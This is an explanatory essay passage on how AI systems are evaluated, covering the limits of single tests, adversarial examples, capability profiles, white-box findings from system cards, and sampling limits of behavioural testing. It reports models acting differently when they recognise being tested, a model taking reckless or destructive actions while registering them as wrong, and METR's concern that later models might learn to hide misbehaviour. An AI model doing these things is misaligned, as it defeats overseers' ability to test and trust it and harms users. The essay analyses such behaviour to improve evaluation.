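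Because abilities vary so much from task to task, any one test is weaker evidence of general ability. Suppose a system with broad ability passes a certain test 70 per cent of the time, and a system without it passes 50 per cent of the time. If the chance that a system has broad ability is 50 per cent before the test, a pass raises it only to 58 per cent, and a failure lowers it only to 38 per cent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that sceptics shouldn't treat one bizarre mistake as proof that a system lacks general intelligence, and that enthusiasts shouldn't treat a high IQ score as proof that a system has it.

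Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is an image classifier that mislabels a picture after someone makes changes too small for a person to see. Critics have taken such mistakes to show that the classifier never learned what the objects were. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't detect. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which don't show that people can't see.

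The comparison is fair for isolated mistakes, but some failures reveal how a system got other answers right. BERT failed when shared words pointed to the wrong answer, which showed that many of its correct answers had depended on them. An evaluator should therefore ask whether whatever explains a failure also explains the earlier passes. If so, the high score measured something other than the intended ability; otherwise, the failure shows only a gap in that ability.

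A profile of several scores avoids some of these problems. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight capabilities for each AI system. Anyone using such a profile still has to decide how the capabilities combine in a real job. If strengths compensate for weaknesses, a system that scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two capabilities might do as well as one that scores 0.6 on both. If the job depends on the weakest capability, the first system will do much worse. The study includes simulations under both assumptions and several in between.

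### Evidence from inside in system cards

Developers can also look inside the models they test. They have a particular reason to do so because models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic included a section of white-box investigations in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report it published on the model's abilities and risks.

The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports behavioural tests of honesty, sabotage and misuse, along with several ways of reading the model's activations, which Anthropic describes as experiments with practical tools for investigating behaviour. In one experiment, researchers suppressed the activations that represent being tested, then repeated the behavioural tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the finding that certain kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation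 with harmful instructions and misuse, while other tests changed little.

Suppressing the activations linked to whether a request is a test, like swapping "spider" for "ant", tested one of the model's capacities. Anthropic concluded from the result that the ordinary tests might understate how often the model would assist with misuse in real use. Its other explanation was that these activations may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and might play the same role with real users. In that case, suppressing them would remove a safeguard that also works outside tests, and the ordinary results would be accurate. Researchers could start to decide between these explanations by checking whether the same activations appear when real users make harmful requests.

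Analysis of Claude Mythos 5's activations changed the interpretation of behaviour that tests had already found. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its activations indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out, whereas an observer might have supposed that it hadn't registered that they were wrong. If so, teaching the model which actions are forbidden probably won't be enough to prevent them. However, finding information in a model's activations doesn't show how the model uses it.

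In both cards, the white-box evidence qualified the behavioural results without replacing them. Researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests and measured how its behaviour changed, and they examined Mythos 5's activations during actions that were visible in the records. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol relied more heavily on outputs. METR found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so obvious, and said it would worry more if a later model seemed to misbehave much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out without deep access to internal systems.

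### Harm and usefulness come through outputs

The best practical defence of behavioural tests is that AI systems help or harm people through their outputs. If a model contains instructions for making a poison but would never reveal them under any circumstances, those instructions harm nobody. A model that translates a contract correctly is useful whether or not it understands contracts. Someone deciding whether to release a model can therefore accept that a person can think without visibly acting, and still care mainly about what the model would do.

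A claim about what a model would do covers far more situations than anyone can test. Suppose developers try 1,000 requests, chosen at random from those that users will make, and the model gives no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers were 0.3 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. At a million requests a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 harmful answers.

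Even this calculation is optimistic, because developers can't randomly sample requests that nobody has made yet. People who want a harmful answer will also keep trying until they find a prompt that works. ARC Prize similarly warns that the games in its own benchmark have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world. Harding and Sharadin recommend choosing test questions that resemble what a model will meet in use, but this helps only as far as developers can predict that use.

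The conditions can change as well as the questions. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful answer before it reaches the user. The model and filter together can't give the user a harmful answer, but the model still could if somebody removed the filter. A test of the complete product would be accurate as long as the product stayed the same.

Even evaluators who care only about outputs have a reason to find out how a system produces them, because the method affects what the system will do in situations they didn't test. The carrying program and the table program both answer every two-digit sum correctly. A shopkeeper who only ever adds two prices, neither above £99, can use either program, but he will need to know which one he has before he raises any price above £99.
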